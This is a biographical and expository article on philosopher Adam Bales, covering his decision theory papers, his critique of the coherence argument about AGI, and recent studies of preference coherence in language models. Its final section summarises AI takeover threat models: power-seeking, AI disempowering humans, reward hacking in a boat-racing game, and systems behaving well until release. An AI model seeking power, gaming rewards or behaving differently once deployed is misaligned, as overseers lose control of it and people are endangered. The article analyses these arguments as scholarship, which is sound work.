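# Adam Bales: from decision theory to the philosophy of AI risk

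## Training and early work on rational choice, 2012–2022

Adam Bales is a philosopher who works on decision theory, ethics and the philosophy of artificial intelligence. He started with theories of rational choice and turned to advanced AI while at the University of Oxford. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, now lists his affiliation as Google DeepMind.

Bales took an MA at Monash University (2012–2013) and a PhD at Cambridge (2014–2017). From 2017 to 2021 he held a Junior Research Fellowship, a fixed-term research post, at St John's College, Cambridge, according to the University of Oxford's profile page *Adam Bales*. Most of his publications from these years concern the dispute over whether an agent should care about what her choice causes or what it indicates.

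### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists study how an agent should choose when she does not know what her choice will lead to. Their standard tool is expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability she gives it. Suppose a bet costs $4 and pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility to her. She is equally likely to gain $6 or lose $4, so the bet's expected utility is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1. Declining is worth 0, so she should bet. The general rule, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, is to take an option whose utility is at least as high as that of every other option.

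The probabilities of a coin toss stay the same whatever the agent does. In other cases they depend on her act, and philosophers disagree about which kind of dependence matters. Newcomb's problem illustrates this disagreement. A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor with a 99% success rate put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to one-box, and otherwise left it empty. She knows all of this.

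On evidential decision theory (EDT), a rational agent picks the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. EDT therefore favours one-boxing, which has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing would be a strong sign that the opaque box is empty, so its expected value is only $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. On causal decision theory (CDT), a rational agent picks the act with the best expected causal effects, and nothing she does today can change what the predictor did yesterday. If *p* is her probability that the million is there, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever *p* is, so CDT favours two-boxing.

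### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers taunt two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" One-boxers end up far richer on average, and the agent knows this before she chooses. They conclude that two-boxing is irrational, and that CDT, which requires it, is false. David Lewis, a leading defender of CDT, thought the exchange ended in a standoff, and in 2018 Bales tried to explain why it does.

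He starts with a case without a predictor. Everyone in two equally large groups, one black-haired and one blonde, chooses between a button marked "black" and one marked "blonde". Pressing the button that matches their hair pays black-haired people $1,000,000 and blonde people $100. Pressing the other button pays nothing. If 99% of each group press the matching button, those who press "black" average $990,000 and those who press "blonde" average $99. But these averages mostly reflect people's luck in their hair color, and a blonde person who pressed "black" because of them would get nothing.

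Bales concludes from this that comparing how well agents do is a fair test of the rationality of their decisions only if their circumstances match in everything except the decisions themselves and whatever those decisions make a difference to. He deliberately leaves "make a difference" unanalysed, because the two camps disagree about what it means. If it means causing, then one-boxers and two-boxers are like the two hair colours, because most one-boxers faced a full box, most two-boxers faced an empty one, and neither group caused the contents. The comparison is then unfair and the taunt fails. If it means providing evidence, the comparison is fair and the taunt succeeds, but only for someone who has already given up the causal reading, and with it CDT.

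Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden claimed in 2016 to have found a version without this flaw. In their case a perfect predictor, whom Bales names Houdini, fills three crates based on which one he expects the agent to take. Agents who take crate A leave with $1,000,000, and agents who take crate C leave with nothing. A follower of CDT still reasons her way to C. Crate B is never worse than A and sometimes better, so she will not take A. She concludes that Houdini did not predict A, and with that possibility ruled out, C is never worse than B and sometimes better. But when an agent takes C, all three crates are empty, so even on a causal comparison C only ties with A, and on an evidential comparison it does much worse. Since neither comparison favours C, Hare and Hedden saw no stalemate.

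Bales replied that the stalemate arose because the charge against CDT depends on the evidential reading, not because each side had a comparison it could win. The new case depends on that reading too, because on the causal reading the people who took C did as well as anyone could have done with empty crates. His reply seems right, but it only defends CDT against the charge and doesn't give anyone a reason to accept the theory.

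Bales closed by suggesting, more speculatively, that deadlock in decision theory may be inescapable. Wells challenges this in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. He agrees that the old argument fails, since doing well because of one's opportunities is different from doing well because of one's decisions. He then builds a new problem and a new "why ain'cha rich?" argument, this time against EDT, which he holds is sound. If he is right, an argument from success can settle something in this debate, and only Bales's narrower verdict on the original argument survives. An evidentialist will want to know whether "equal opportunity" is itself implicitly a causal notion. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents this dispute as a dialogue in which the two-boxer complains that the one-boxer compares people who had different opportunities, and then has to work out which comparison would be fair.

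### Egan's button and the nature of options

In 2007, Andy Egan raised a different objection to CDT, using cases in which it seems to recommend something reckless. In the best known, Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would prefer a world without them, but he would much rather live alongside psychopaths than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press such a button. Bales's 2020 defence of CDT uses a variant he credits to the philosopher Richard Holton, in which Lil can press a button that permanently deactivates all androids. She mildly wants the androids gone and strongly wants to live. She thinks she is probably human, but she knows that humans tend not to press such buttons and that androids, which have a built-in self-destructive streak, tend to do so.

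Suppose the probability that Lil is an android is 0.01, her own death has a utility of −100, and the end of the androids has a utility of +5. Pressing cannot turn her into an android, so CDT still uses 0.01 when evaluating that option. The expected utility of pressing is 0.01 × (−95) + 0.99 × 5 = 4, and that of refraining is 0. CDT therefore recommends pressing, even though anyone who presses is almost certainly an android about to switch herself off.

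Bales's answer depends on what counts as an option. Hedden had argued that an agent's options are decisions rather than acts. An agent may be wrong about which acts she can perform, and a theory meant to guide her cannot require acts that she cannot perform or does not know she can perform. She does know which decisions she can make. Bales adds that to decide is to form an intention, and he takes his account of intentions from Holton and Michael Bratman. On this account, an agent will carry out an intention unless she reconsiders and revises it. Whether she reconsiders depends mostly on her habits, which can be rational or irrational.

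He proposes a rule of thumb for such habits. An agent should reconsider an intention when much more seems to be at stake than when she formed it, and keep to it when much less does. If the stakes are similar, either is acceptable. For example, Gareth resolves while sober not to drive after more than two beers, because he might kill someone. Once drunk, he sees only the inconvenience of leaving the car behind, so he should keep his resolution. Intan resolves not to dance when drunk, to avoid embarrassment. If she later thinks that letting go would do her good, she may reasonably reconsider.

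Suppose Lil now forms the intention to press. Only an android would be likely to do that, so her probability of being one rises to, say, 0.99. She now thinks her own life is at stake, not just the survival of the androids, so she reconsiders. CDT now values keeping the intention at 0.99 × (−95) + 0.01 × 5 = −94, and dropping it at 0. She drops it and intends to refrain. That intention is stable, because she formed it when she thought her life was at stake, and the only reason against it now is that some androids would survive. If she can foresee that an intention to press would end in refraining anyway, forming it would only waste effort, so CDT favours refraining from the start.

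Bales considers a competing rule that people should not reconsider a resolution because of a change they foresaw. The rule would apply to Lil, who foresaw hers. Bales responds with the example of Charlie, a boy who learns why older boys become interested in girls and resolves never to date one. Charlie also foresaw the change, but he clearly should reconsider when it happens, so the stakes matter more than whether the change was foreseen.

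The weak point in Bales's defence is that it relies on habit as well as CDT. Once Lil intends to refrain, she again believes she is human, and if she consulted CDT at that moment, it would recommend pressing the button. Only the rule about stakes keeps her from consulting it. Bales accepts this. He holds that CDT evaluates decisions and not habits, and grants that his defence does not apply to a broader CDT that covers both. Causal theorists can therefore escape Egan's case if they accept this picture of intentions.

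Others have drawn different lessons from Egan's counterexamples. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, accepts them and builds a new theory to accommodate them, staying as close to CDT as he can. Armendt, in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, keeps CDT "unadorned" and combines it with a model of how an agent's beliefs change as she deliberates.

Cases with a safe option, which Jack Spencer and Ian Wells have pressed against CDT, are a harder test for Bales. Suppose an envelope holds $40 and two opaque boxes hold $100 between them. A good predictor has put all the money in one box if it expects the agent to take the other, or split it evenly if it expects her to take the envelope. Whatever she believes, the expected contents of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more and CDT never favours the envelope. Yet people who pick a box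 usually find it empty. Reconsidering doesn't help, because an agent who doubts one box will switch to the other. In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) replies, without relying on the nature of intentions, that CDT recommends the gamble only if we assume the agent is neutral about risk.

Bales wrote two more papers on problems for CDT. *The pauper's problem* (2016) discusses a scenario from one of Lewis's letters in which an agent knows in advance how a chance process will turn out. Gallow later argued in *Decision and foreknowledge* that such cases raise no new problem for CDT. In *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders* (2022), Bales answered two pragmatic arguments against decision theory and set out what such an argument would need to succeed. He also returned to self-binding in a co-written 2021 paper defending the view that resolutions give people second-order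 reasons to act as they resolved.

### Rational permissibility as an indeterminate notion

If no neutral argument decides between CDT and EDT, perhaps neither is simply correct. In *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism* (2018), Bales argues that rational permissibility is indeterminate and that CDT and EDT each correspond to one "sharpening" of it, or one way of making the vague concept precise. For example, a paint swatch on the border between red and orange is red on some sharpenings of "red" and not on others, and there is no further fact about which color it really is. On the pluralist view, Newcomb's problem is also a borderline case. Two-boxing is permissible only on the CDT sharpening, and one-boxing only on the EDT sharpening. Where the two theories agree, permissibility is determinate.

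An agent facing the boxes may find this of little help. Bales (2017), in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, written at Trinity College, Cambridge, addresses that worry in general terms. One existing proposal was that there is no fact about whether an indeterminately permissible option is worth choosing, and another was that all such options are worth choosing when nothing better is available. Bales refutes both with a case in which the first sharpening ranks three options O1 over O2 over O3, and the second ranks O2 and O3 equal and both above O1. Each option is indeterminately permissible, because it is best or tied for best on one sharpening and impermissible on the other. But O2 is better than O3 on the first sharpening and equal to it on the second, so nobody should choose O3.

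Bales rejects all but two principles. Under the more modest one, an indeterminately permissible option is worth choosing unless some alternative is at least as good on every sharpening and better on at least one. Under the other, the agent adds up each option's value across the sharpenings and takes the option with the highest total, which allows her to hedge. The two principles give different results when applied to Newcomb's problem. Under the modest principle, she may take one box or two, since each wins on one sharpening. Adding up dollar values heavily favours one-boxing, which is ahead by $979,000 on the evidential sharpening and behind by only $1,000 on the causal one. A causal theorist would hardly regard that sum as neutral, and Bales notes that anyone who wants to use it must explain where the values come from.

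Two papers Bales co-wrote, both from 2020, also concern the difference between what is permissible and what is best. Their subject is supererogation, meaning acts beyond the call of duty. One argues that some acts go beyond the call of *rational* duty. The other shows that a sequence of supererogatory acts and omissions can be objectionable even if each choice in it is permissible.

### Choosing with incomplete preferences

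Bales's earliest paper, written with Cohen and Handfield, questions whether a rational agent can rank any two outcomes, as CDT and EDT both normally assume. *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (2014) begins with a dilemma. A flood threatens your mother and an avalanche threatens your father. You can save only one of them, and you have no preference. Then you remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not of avalanche victims. You would rather have the counselling than not if your mother died, but it doesn't settle whom to save.

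That detail shows that you do not value the two rescues equally. If you did, any small improvement to one would break the tie. Your preferences are incomplete, meaning that you neither prefer one outcome to the other nor are indifferent between them. Standard expected utility theory can't guide your choice, because it assigns each outcome a real number, and any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger. Bales and colleagues think the theory should change. They add that a finite mind could hardly hold coherent preferences over infinitely many outcomes, and that being rational can't require doing the impossible.

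They defend one condition on any replacement, which they call Competitiveness, but do not offer a full replacement. Under this condition, an act that does not affect the probabilities of the states of the world is permissible if, in every state, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. This modest-sounding condition conflicts with Caspar Hare's theory of prospectism, which permits an act only if it maximises expected utility on at least one consistent way of filling the gaps in the agent's preferences.

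The clash appears in a game of Hare's. You have no preference between items A and B, and adding a dollar to either would not make you prefer it. One item is in the left box and the other is in the right, as decided by a coin toss whose result you do not know. You do know that the right box also contains a dollar.

| | A is in the right box | B is in the right box |
|---|---|---|
| Take right | A + $1 | B + $1 |
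| Take left | B | A |

Prospectism requires you to take the right box because, however you fill the gaps in your preferences, it offers the same even chance of A or B as the left box, plus a dollar. Competitiveness permits you to take either box, because you have no preference between the two outcomes in either column.

Hare argued that the dollar is a reason to go right and that nothing is a reason to go left. Bales and colleagues answer that reasons can't be separated so neatly. In their counterexample, a charity puts a voucher for a suit shop (A) in one box and a voucher for a casual clothes shop (B) in the other. If a coin lands heads, the right box has voucher A, the left has voucher B, and the charity adds a suit to both boxes. If it lands tails, the vouchers are swapped and neither box has a suit. The right box always has an extra dollar. You badly want both a suit and casual clothes,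 and only the left box can give you both. Counted item by item, the boxes offer equal chances of each voucher and of the suit, so the dollar should make the right box the better choice, but the left box is clearly better.

They also point out that prospectism's verdict depends on the two boxes offering matching chances. If a die roll decides instead, so that A has a one-in-six chance of being in the right box, the chances no longer match and prospectism permits taking either one, even though the dollar is still there.

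The fullest reply came eleven years later. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend the rule that one must prefer a gamble that gives the same chances of better outcomes, and reject a close relative of Competitiveness. They argue for this partly by explaining why the dollar matters. Suppose the items are careers, one as a lawyer (better paid) and one as a poet (more fulfilling). Across the two sides of the coin, the boxes are equal in fulfilment and everything else you care about except money, and the right box pays a dollar more. The suit example does not count against this version of Hare's thought, which weighs considerations as they occur in whole outcomes and does not count items separately.

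Their direct argument is more threatening. Call someone coin-flip indifferent between X and Y if she does not mind which of them goes with heads and which with tails. Francis and Gustafsson first show that this attitude carries over from one pair to the next. Take three equally likely states and four gambles:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | X | Z | Y |
| G2 | Y | Z | X |
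| G3 | Z | Y | X |
| G4 | Z | X | Y |

Each gamble differs from the one above it by a single swap, either of X with Y or of Y with Z. Under the Sure-Thing Principle, an agent can ignore states where two gambles give the same result, so someone who is coin-flip indifferent between X and Y and between Y and Z must be indifferent between each gamble and the next. By transitivity, she is then indifferent between G1 and G4. Those two gambles give the same result in state 3 and differ only by a swap of X with Z, so she is coin-flip indifferent between X and Z as well.

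Now let X be an apple, Y poison and Z an orange. Each fruit is better than poison in every respect, so she can compare either one with poison, and surely she does not mind which side of a fair coin brings the fruit and which the poison. It follows that she is coin-flip indifferent between the apple and the orange, even if she cannot rank them. Swapping A and B between the boxes in Hare's game therefore makes no difference to her, and adding a dollar to both outcomes is an improvement, so she must prefer the right box.

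Anyone who wants to keep Competitiveness has to reject transitivity, the Sure-Thing Principle or indifference between the sides of a coin in cases as simple as apple and poison. All three are hard to give up, and the 2014 paper contains no ready answer. Its point about the die still applies, however, since stochastic dominance also gives no guidance once the chances stop matching. The reply is also conditional on incomplete preferences being rational, which Francis and Gustafsson think is far from clear.

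One familiar reason to doubt it is a problem that Bales and colleagues raised but deliberately set aside. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B, or between A and a slightly improved B+, but prefers B+ to B. She may swap A for B, pay ten cents to trade B for B+, swap B+ for A, and begin again, losing ten cents each time. Her preferences make her exploitable because they leave her willing to accept a series of trades that guarantees a loss. In the 2014 paper, Bales and colleagues suggest that she might protect herself by committing to plans or by taking her past choices into account. Bales returned to exploitability in 2023, this time for advanced AI systems.

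## Oxford and the question of whether advanced AI will maximise expected utility, 2023

The Global Priorities Institute opened at the University of Oxford in 2018 and brought together philosophers, economists and psychologists to study how people can do the most good. Its early research centred on longtermism, roughly the idea that the most cost-effective way to do good is to influence the very far future. In autumn 2020 the institute advertised four-year posts in philosophy. It particularly wanted specialists in moral philosophy or decision theory, according to the Australasian Association of Philosophy's *Research positions at the Oxford University Global Priorities Institute* (2020). Bales started there in October 2021, according to the institute's review of that year.

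Bales became a senior research fellow and assistant director for philosophy at GPI, and was a research fellow at Reuben College, Oxford. When the institute's director resigned, she announced that he would be acting director.

His interests shifted during these years. His profile at the philosophy faculty lists beneficence, moral progress and the overlap between ethics and decision theory. His later profile at Reuben College, Oxford, lists only the ethical and social questions that AI raises. Neither profile explains the change. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was moving in the same direction, and *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, which it published, describes AI as "a new focus area".

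In *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, Bales (2023) asks whether anyone can predict how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would behave. By AGI he means AI at least roughly comparable to humans across creative, scientific, economic, political and military tasks. He puts little weight on surveys that gave even odds of human-level AI by about 2060, because experts in machine learning may not be experts in forecasting it. He argues for studying AGI early by citing nuclear weapons, since countries had built about 64,000 warheads by 1986, while scientists were still working out that using them could cause a nuclear winter.

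### The coherence argument

In 2007 and 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system will have "vulnerabilities", or ways of losing resources for nothing, unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. He thought that AI systems could remove such weaknesses by rewriting their own code. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, developed the idea in essays from 2015 and 2019. He argued that many separate theorems point to the conclusion that an agent whose choices fit no expected utility calculation will somewhere defeat its own aims, like someone who pays a cent to flip a switch and another cent to flip it back. Very capable systems would presumably not do that. Many writers then inferred that such systems would seek power and resist shutdown.

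This is the coherence argument, and Bales first makes it precise. He needs only the claim that an AGI will act *as if* maximising expected utility, whatever happens inside it. Its preferences are its dispositions to choose, and it has them over prospects, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Leaving your umbrella at home, for instance, might be a prospect with a 0.2 chance of staying dry and a 0.8 chance of getting wet. Write A ≻ B if the agent prefers A to B, and A ≽ B if it prefers A or is indifferent. There are four axioms:

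- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse than B. Both gambles must give A and C a chance above zero.
- Independence: if A ≻ B, then a chance *p* of A and otherwise C is better than the same chance of B and otherwise C, for any C and any *p* strictly between 0 and 1.

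A representation theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms will behave as if it gave each outcome a utility and maximised the expected total. The best-known version is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, a middling outcome's utility is the chance *p* at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble with chance *p* of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. Continuity and the other axioms guarantee that such a *p* exists. Independence then ensures that the agent values more complicated gambles by the average utility of their parts, weighted by probability.

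The theorem does not show that any agent will satisfy the axioms. Money pumps are meant to give a reason to think agents will. Suppose an agent prefers bananas to apples, carrots to bananas and apples to carrots, which violates transitivity. It starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a banana, a penny to swap that for a carrot, and a penny to get an apple back. It ends up with an apple again, but has lost three pence.

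Bales's version of the argument has three premises, all of which he rejects. The first, *Exploitability*, is that a money pump of this kind supports each axiom. The second, *Avoidance*, is that AGI will not be exploitable. Together, these imply that AGI will act as if maximising expected utility. The third, *Informativeness*, is that knowing this would help people predict what AGI will do.

### Exploitability and the one-penny payment

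The argument from exploitability fails because nobody has found a money pump against agents that violate continuity. The closest example, which Bales takes from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, involves an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, where C is some disaster. The agent violates continuity because it would rather have B for certain than any gamble between A and C, however small the risk of C.

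Let A− be A minus one penny, and assume that A− is still better than B. The agent prefers A− to B and B to every gamble between A and C, so by transitivity it prefers A− to every such gamble. It will therefore pay the penny to remove any risk of C, however small, whether the risk is 10%, 1% or 0.01%.

An expected utility maximiser would eventually stop paying. If the penny is worth one unit of utility and C is a million units worse than A, it pays only when the risk of C is above one in a million. The agent who violates continuity never stops. Each payment removes a real risk of something it regards as terrible, though paying forever may look foolish. Because the agent doesn't face a guaranteed loss, Bales calls it "quasi-exploitable" rather than exploitable.

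Perhaps AGI would avoid this too, but Bales sees no reason to assume so. An AGI that counts suffering in proportion to the number of sufferers might treat infinite suffering as infinitely bad, and then accept a fixed loss to avoid any chance of it, however small. Such an AGI would still not be easy to swindle. If someone promised it infinite value for £100, it would have to consider whether he was lying and whether the £100 would do more good elsewhere.

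Bales prefers two other repairs. One is to use a formal model without continuity, though a model with fewer constraints may predict less. The other is to keep continuity as a simplifying assumption. Either would preserve much of the original argument, so the gap he finds is fairly small.

### Thornley and the case of completeness

Elliott Thornley, a colleague of Bales's at GPI, made a more damaging objection in the same year. In *There are no coherence theorems*, written under the name EJT, he examined the theorems that people had cited and found that none of them proves the claim the argument relies on. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses. Dutch book arguments, which derive guaranteed losses from incoherent beliefs, put no constraints on preferences. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes completeness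 and transitivity.

The remaining arguments are money pumps, and Thornley argues that the one for completeness fails. Suppose an agent prefers A to A− but cannot rank B against either. It may swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up with something worse than it started with. But it can avoid this with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up A for B, it would then refuse to swap B for A−. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A− to B.

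The policy could force an agent to act against a preference if the agent had turned down A and then had to choose between B and C, with A ≻ B ≻ C. The policy rules out B, but C is even worse. However, an agent that knew which trades were coming and could think ahead would never have given up A, because both remaining options were worse. The policy is therefore safe for an agent with that foresight and transitive strict preferences.

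Gustafsson has a stronger money-pump argument for completeness, but it assumes that only the options still ahead matter to a rational choice. Thornley answers that a prediction about AI would need to assume that advanced systems will ignore the options they turned down. He argues that they have good reason not to ignore them. He adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they fail without it. The philosopher Sami Petersen later turned the defence into a formal rule for choosing over time, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024).

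Bales commented on a draft of Thornley's essay but did not fully agree with it. In a note to his own paper, he writes that Thornley asks whether AGI will actually decide by maximising expected utility, whereas he asks only how to model its behaviour. For that purpose, he suspects the money pump for completeness succeeds, but he doesn't explain why. One possible reason comes from Charlie Steiner, who commented on Thornley's essay that an agent that keeps to its past choices will, after enough of them, look from the outside as if its preferences were complete.

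Thornley seems to have the stronger argument. Suppose an agent will choose either a Fabergé egg or a lost wedding album, and will still choose either when a dollar is added to the egg, but always takes the egg with the dollar over the egg alone. An observer can see this pattern without looking inside the agent, and no utility function over eggs, albums and dollars produces it. One could instead assign utilities to whole histories of trades, but Bales himself argues that such freedom makes expected utility theory empty. Thornley's policy does have drawbacks, since the agent needs memory and must know which trades are coming.

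### The costs of avoiding exploitation

The case for expecting AGI to avoid exploitation is that people will put enormous effort into making it capable. Engineers will improve systems, companies will drop the weaker ones, and AI will help train better AI. If exploitability makes a system less competent, this effort should remove that flaw.

Bales begins his reply with a company board, which also faces strong competitive pressure. Its three members rank three plans as follows:

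| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Alice and Bob outvote Carol for X over Y, Bob and Carol outvote Alice for Y over Z, and Alice and Carol outvote Bob for Z over X. The board's preferences are therefore cyclic, even though each member's are transitive. Yet companies still decide by majority vote, presumably because such cycles rarely do them much harm or because voting has other benefits. Bales also notes that greater intelligence may bring more nuanced preferences, which are harder to keep consistent. He offers these points as suggestive, and the board example does not show how a single well-trained system would behave.

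His main argument weighs the benefits of full immunity to money pumps against its drawbacks. Being exploitable in theory does no harm unless someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to take advantage of them and is able to. An agent with odd preferences about a rare mineral is safe from anyone who has none of the mineral. Immunity to money pumps also gives no protection against most of the ways people take advantage of one another, such as fraud, threats, economic power and better information about the stock market, so someone who fails to pump an AGI can try one of those instead. Bales concedes that an adversary with access to an AGI's source code might find its exploitable preferences more easily.

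Making an AGI's preferences consistent takes work that could have gone into making it better at finance, which might protect it more. The calculations also require a lot of computing power. If an agent describes the world with 300 yes-or-no features, there are more than 10^90 possible states to consider. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, likewise lists the assumption of unbounded computing power as a "serious drawback" of the classical picture. Bales does not think this settles the matter, since a system could use a coarser description of the world or approximate the right answer.

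Another problem arises when an AGI designs its successor. Suppose the AGI has circular preferences, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. To give the successor transitive preferences, it must drop or reverse one of these, and it might build a system that prefers A to C. That successor will pay to swap C for A, which the AGI regards as paying to make things worse. This argument works less well for incomplete preferences. If the AGI has no preference between A and C, a successor that pays a penny to swap C for A has not clearly done anything the AGI objects to.

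Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation plausibly outweigh its benefits, though he does not try to measure either. This leaves the weaker claim that the effort put into building AGI will probably push it towards approximating an expected utility maximiser, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk.

Defenders of the coherence argument can accept most of this. In his 2015 essay, Yudkowsky already allowed that advanced agents might only *appear* coherent to humans, who are too weak to catch their mistakes. A reader made a similar point in a comment on *[Linkpost] Will AI avoid exploitation?*, which announced Bales's paper as the first in a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety. A poor chess player may have no better way to predict a stronger one than to expect good moves, even if the stronger player's thinking is messy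 and flawed. Approximate coherence may therefore be enough for prediction. This answers the objection from cost, but not Thornley's argument that an agent can have many gaps in its preferences and still be unexploitable.

### Why any behaviour fits some utility function

Even if an agent were perfectly coherent, we could infer little from that alone. The agent that paid three pence to get its apple back may not have violated transitivity. Perhaps it preferred a banana to an apple at the first trade, a carrot to a banana at the second, and an apple to a carrot at the third. Those preferences are about different times, so they don't form a circle, and the agent got what it wanted at each step. More generally, for any agent, we can define a utility function that assigns a positive value to whatever the agent does and zero to everything else. The agent then maximises expected utility by definition.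 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had made much the same objection in 2018.

Informativeness therefore fails unless something limits which utility functions an AGI could have. Bales suggests looking for such limits by studying current training methods, if AGI is likely to be developed using them, or by arguing that capable agents will tend to have simple utility functions. In a note he adds that the AGI's probabilities need limits too, since strange enough beliefs can also explain any behaviour. But the coherence argument was appealing because it seemed to require almost no knowledge about AGI, and justifying these limits requires such knowledge.

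In 2021 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, had replied to Shah that the important thing is what goes on inside the agent. Suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, and the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars stay put for now, but the second couple has a reason to resolve its conflict and drive off. Similarly, an agent whose inner drives conflict has a reason to make them more consistent, even if some utility function fits its present behaviour. Grace saw this as a force towards coherence, but did not claim to know how strong it is.

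Grace's reply supports the weaker claim that Bales keeps, provided the agent already has something like preferences. Shah granted that the pressure could turn weak goals into strong ones, but argued that coherence arguments cannot show that an intelligent system must have goals at all. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that nobody had explained what it means for a real agent to have the inner preferences that Grace described. Both objections again show the need for knowledge about AGI's goals.

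Bales thinks that once people have that knowledge, they should still keep expected utility theory as one model among several. Game theory (for AGIs that deal with humans and each other), the predictive processing model from cognitive science and informal ideas about goals could each supply some evidence. He expects all of them to be limited, and calls them "small islands of evidence in a vast sea of uncertainty".

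### Coherence in current language models

Researchers have since begun to measure how consistent language models' preferences are. This bears mainly on avoidance, because more capable models should be more coherent if the pressure towards coherence is real. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of possible states of the world. Larger models expressed firmer preferences and kept to them more often when the wording changed. Circular preferences became rarer with size, falling below 1% in the largest models, and a single utility function described larger models' choices better.

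These results support Bales's weaker claim, but they are less informative about completeness. Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a stand-in for completeness, but an agent can be indifferent between many options and still have complete preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses a different index, the probability that a model chooses an option on the intended menu. An agent that cannot rank two options but always picks one of them would get a perfect score. A better test would be to add a small bonus to one option, as in the case of the egg and the album, and check whether the bonus breaks the tie.

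*Incoherent Values?* (2026) also complicates the link between coherence and model size. It tests whether models' preferences carry over to new cases by comparing 30 statements with "ladders" of other statements that rise in steps. If a model's values are coherent, a higher step should win more often than a lower one. The smallest model scored 58.2% with its reasoning mode on, while two larger versions scored 54.1% and 41.3% with reasoning off. Reasoning before answering seems to have mattered more than size. The results also suggest that a utility function can fit a model's answers to one set of questions even if its values don't extend sensibly to others.

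*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) bears more on informativeness. It fitted utilities to the choices of seven models in four areas, including religion and public policy, and used them to predict choices that had been held back. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, was about as predictable as the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 (93.6% against 93.4%). But the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour when the preferred outcomes served as incentives. A utility function that predicts a model's stated preferences may therefore be a poor guide to how the model responds to incentives.

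## Assessing the arguments for AI catastrophe, 2024–2025

An AI system could be dangerous without maximising expected utility, if it has goals that power would help it achieve. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 survey for the journal *Philosophy Compass*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini reviewed two arguments that such systems could cause a catastrophe, meaning globally devastating harm or a threat to humanity's existence, autonomy or potential. They set aside deliberate misuse and asked only whether the arguments make catastrophe plausible.

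### Power-seeking and rapid self-improvement

The argument from power-seeking has four premises:

1. Some advanced AI systems will seek power.
2. Some of those systems will get it.
3. Their having it could be catastrophic for humans.
4. People will build and deploy such systems anyway.

If all four are true, advanced AI poses a risk of catastrophe.

The case for expecting AI to seek power relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that many final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Even an AI that only wants to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers. Such systems might gain power because they are far more capable than any human, because they are easy to copy and become very numerous, or because humans hand it over, as when an army lets AI control its drones. The systems might then compete with humans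 for resources, or disempower them to prevent interference. Developers might deploy such systems anyway because they dismiss the risk, fear losing to competitors, or see no problem in testing because the system behaves well until its release.

One objection is that humans design these systems and can simply make them safe. Bales and his co-authors reply that training can go wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. Developers may reward the wrong thing. For example, an AI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game learned to steer in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. A system may also learn a goal that fits its training but not new situations. One AI learned to collect shields while monsters were attacking it, and kept collecting them when there were no monsters.

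Another objection is that an AI as intelligent as a human would come to share human values. According to the orthogonality thesis, however, almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the thesis if intelligence is skill at finding means to ends, but argue that a truly dangerous AI would also be able to reflect on its goals and revise them. The survey replies that plenty of intelligent people have threatened large parts of humanity without revising their goals in this way.

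Bales and his co-authors have more sympathy for the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's point that what matters is which goals future systems will actually have, and that human intentions and training methods will constrain those goals. Power could be useful for most possible goals but not for those that developers give to AI. It is also unclear whether advanced AI will have goals at all, and the failure of the coherence argument removes one reason to think it will.

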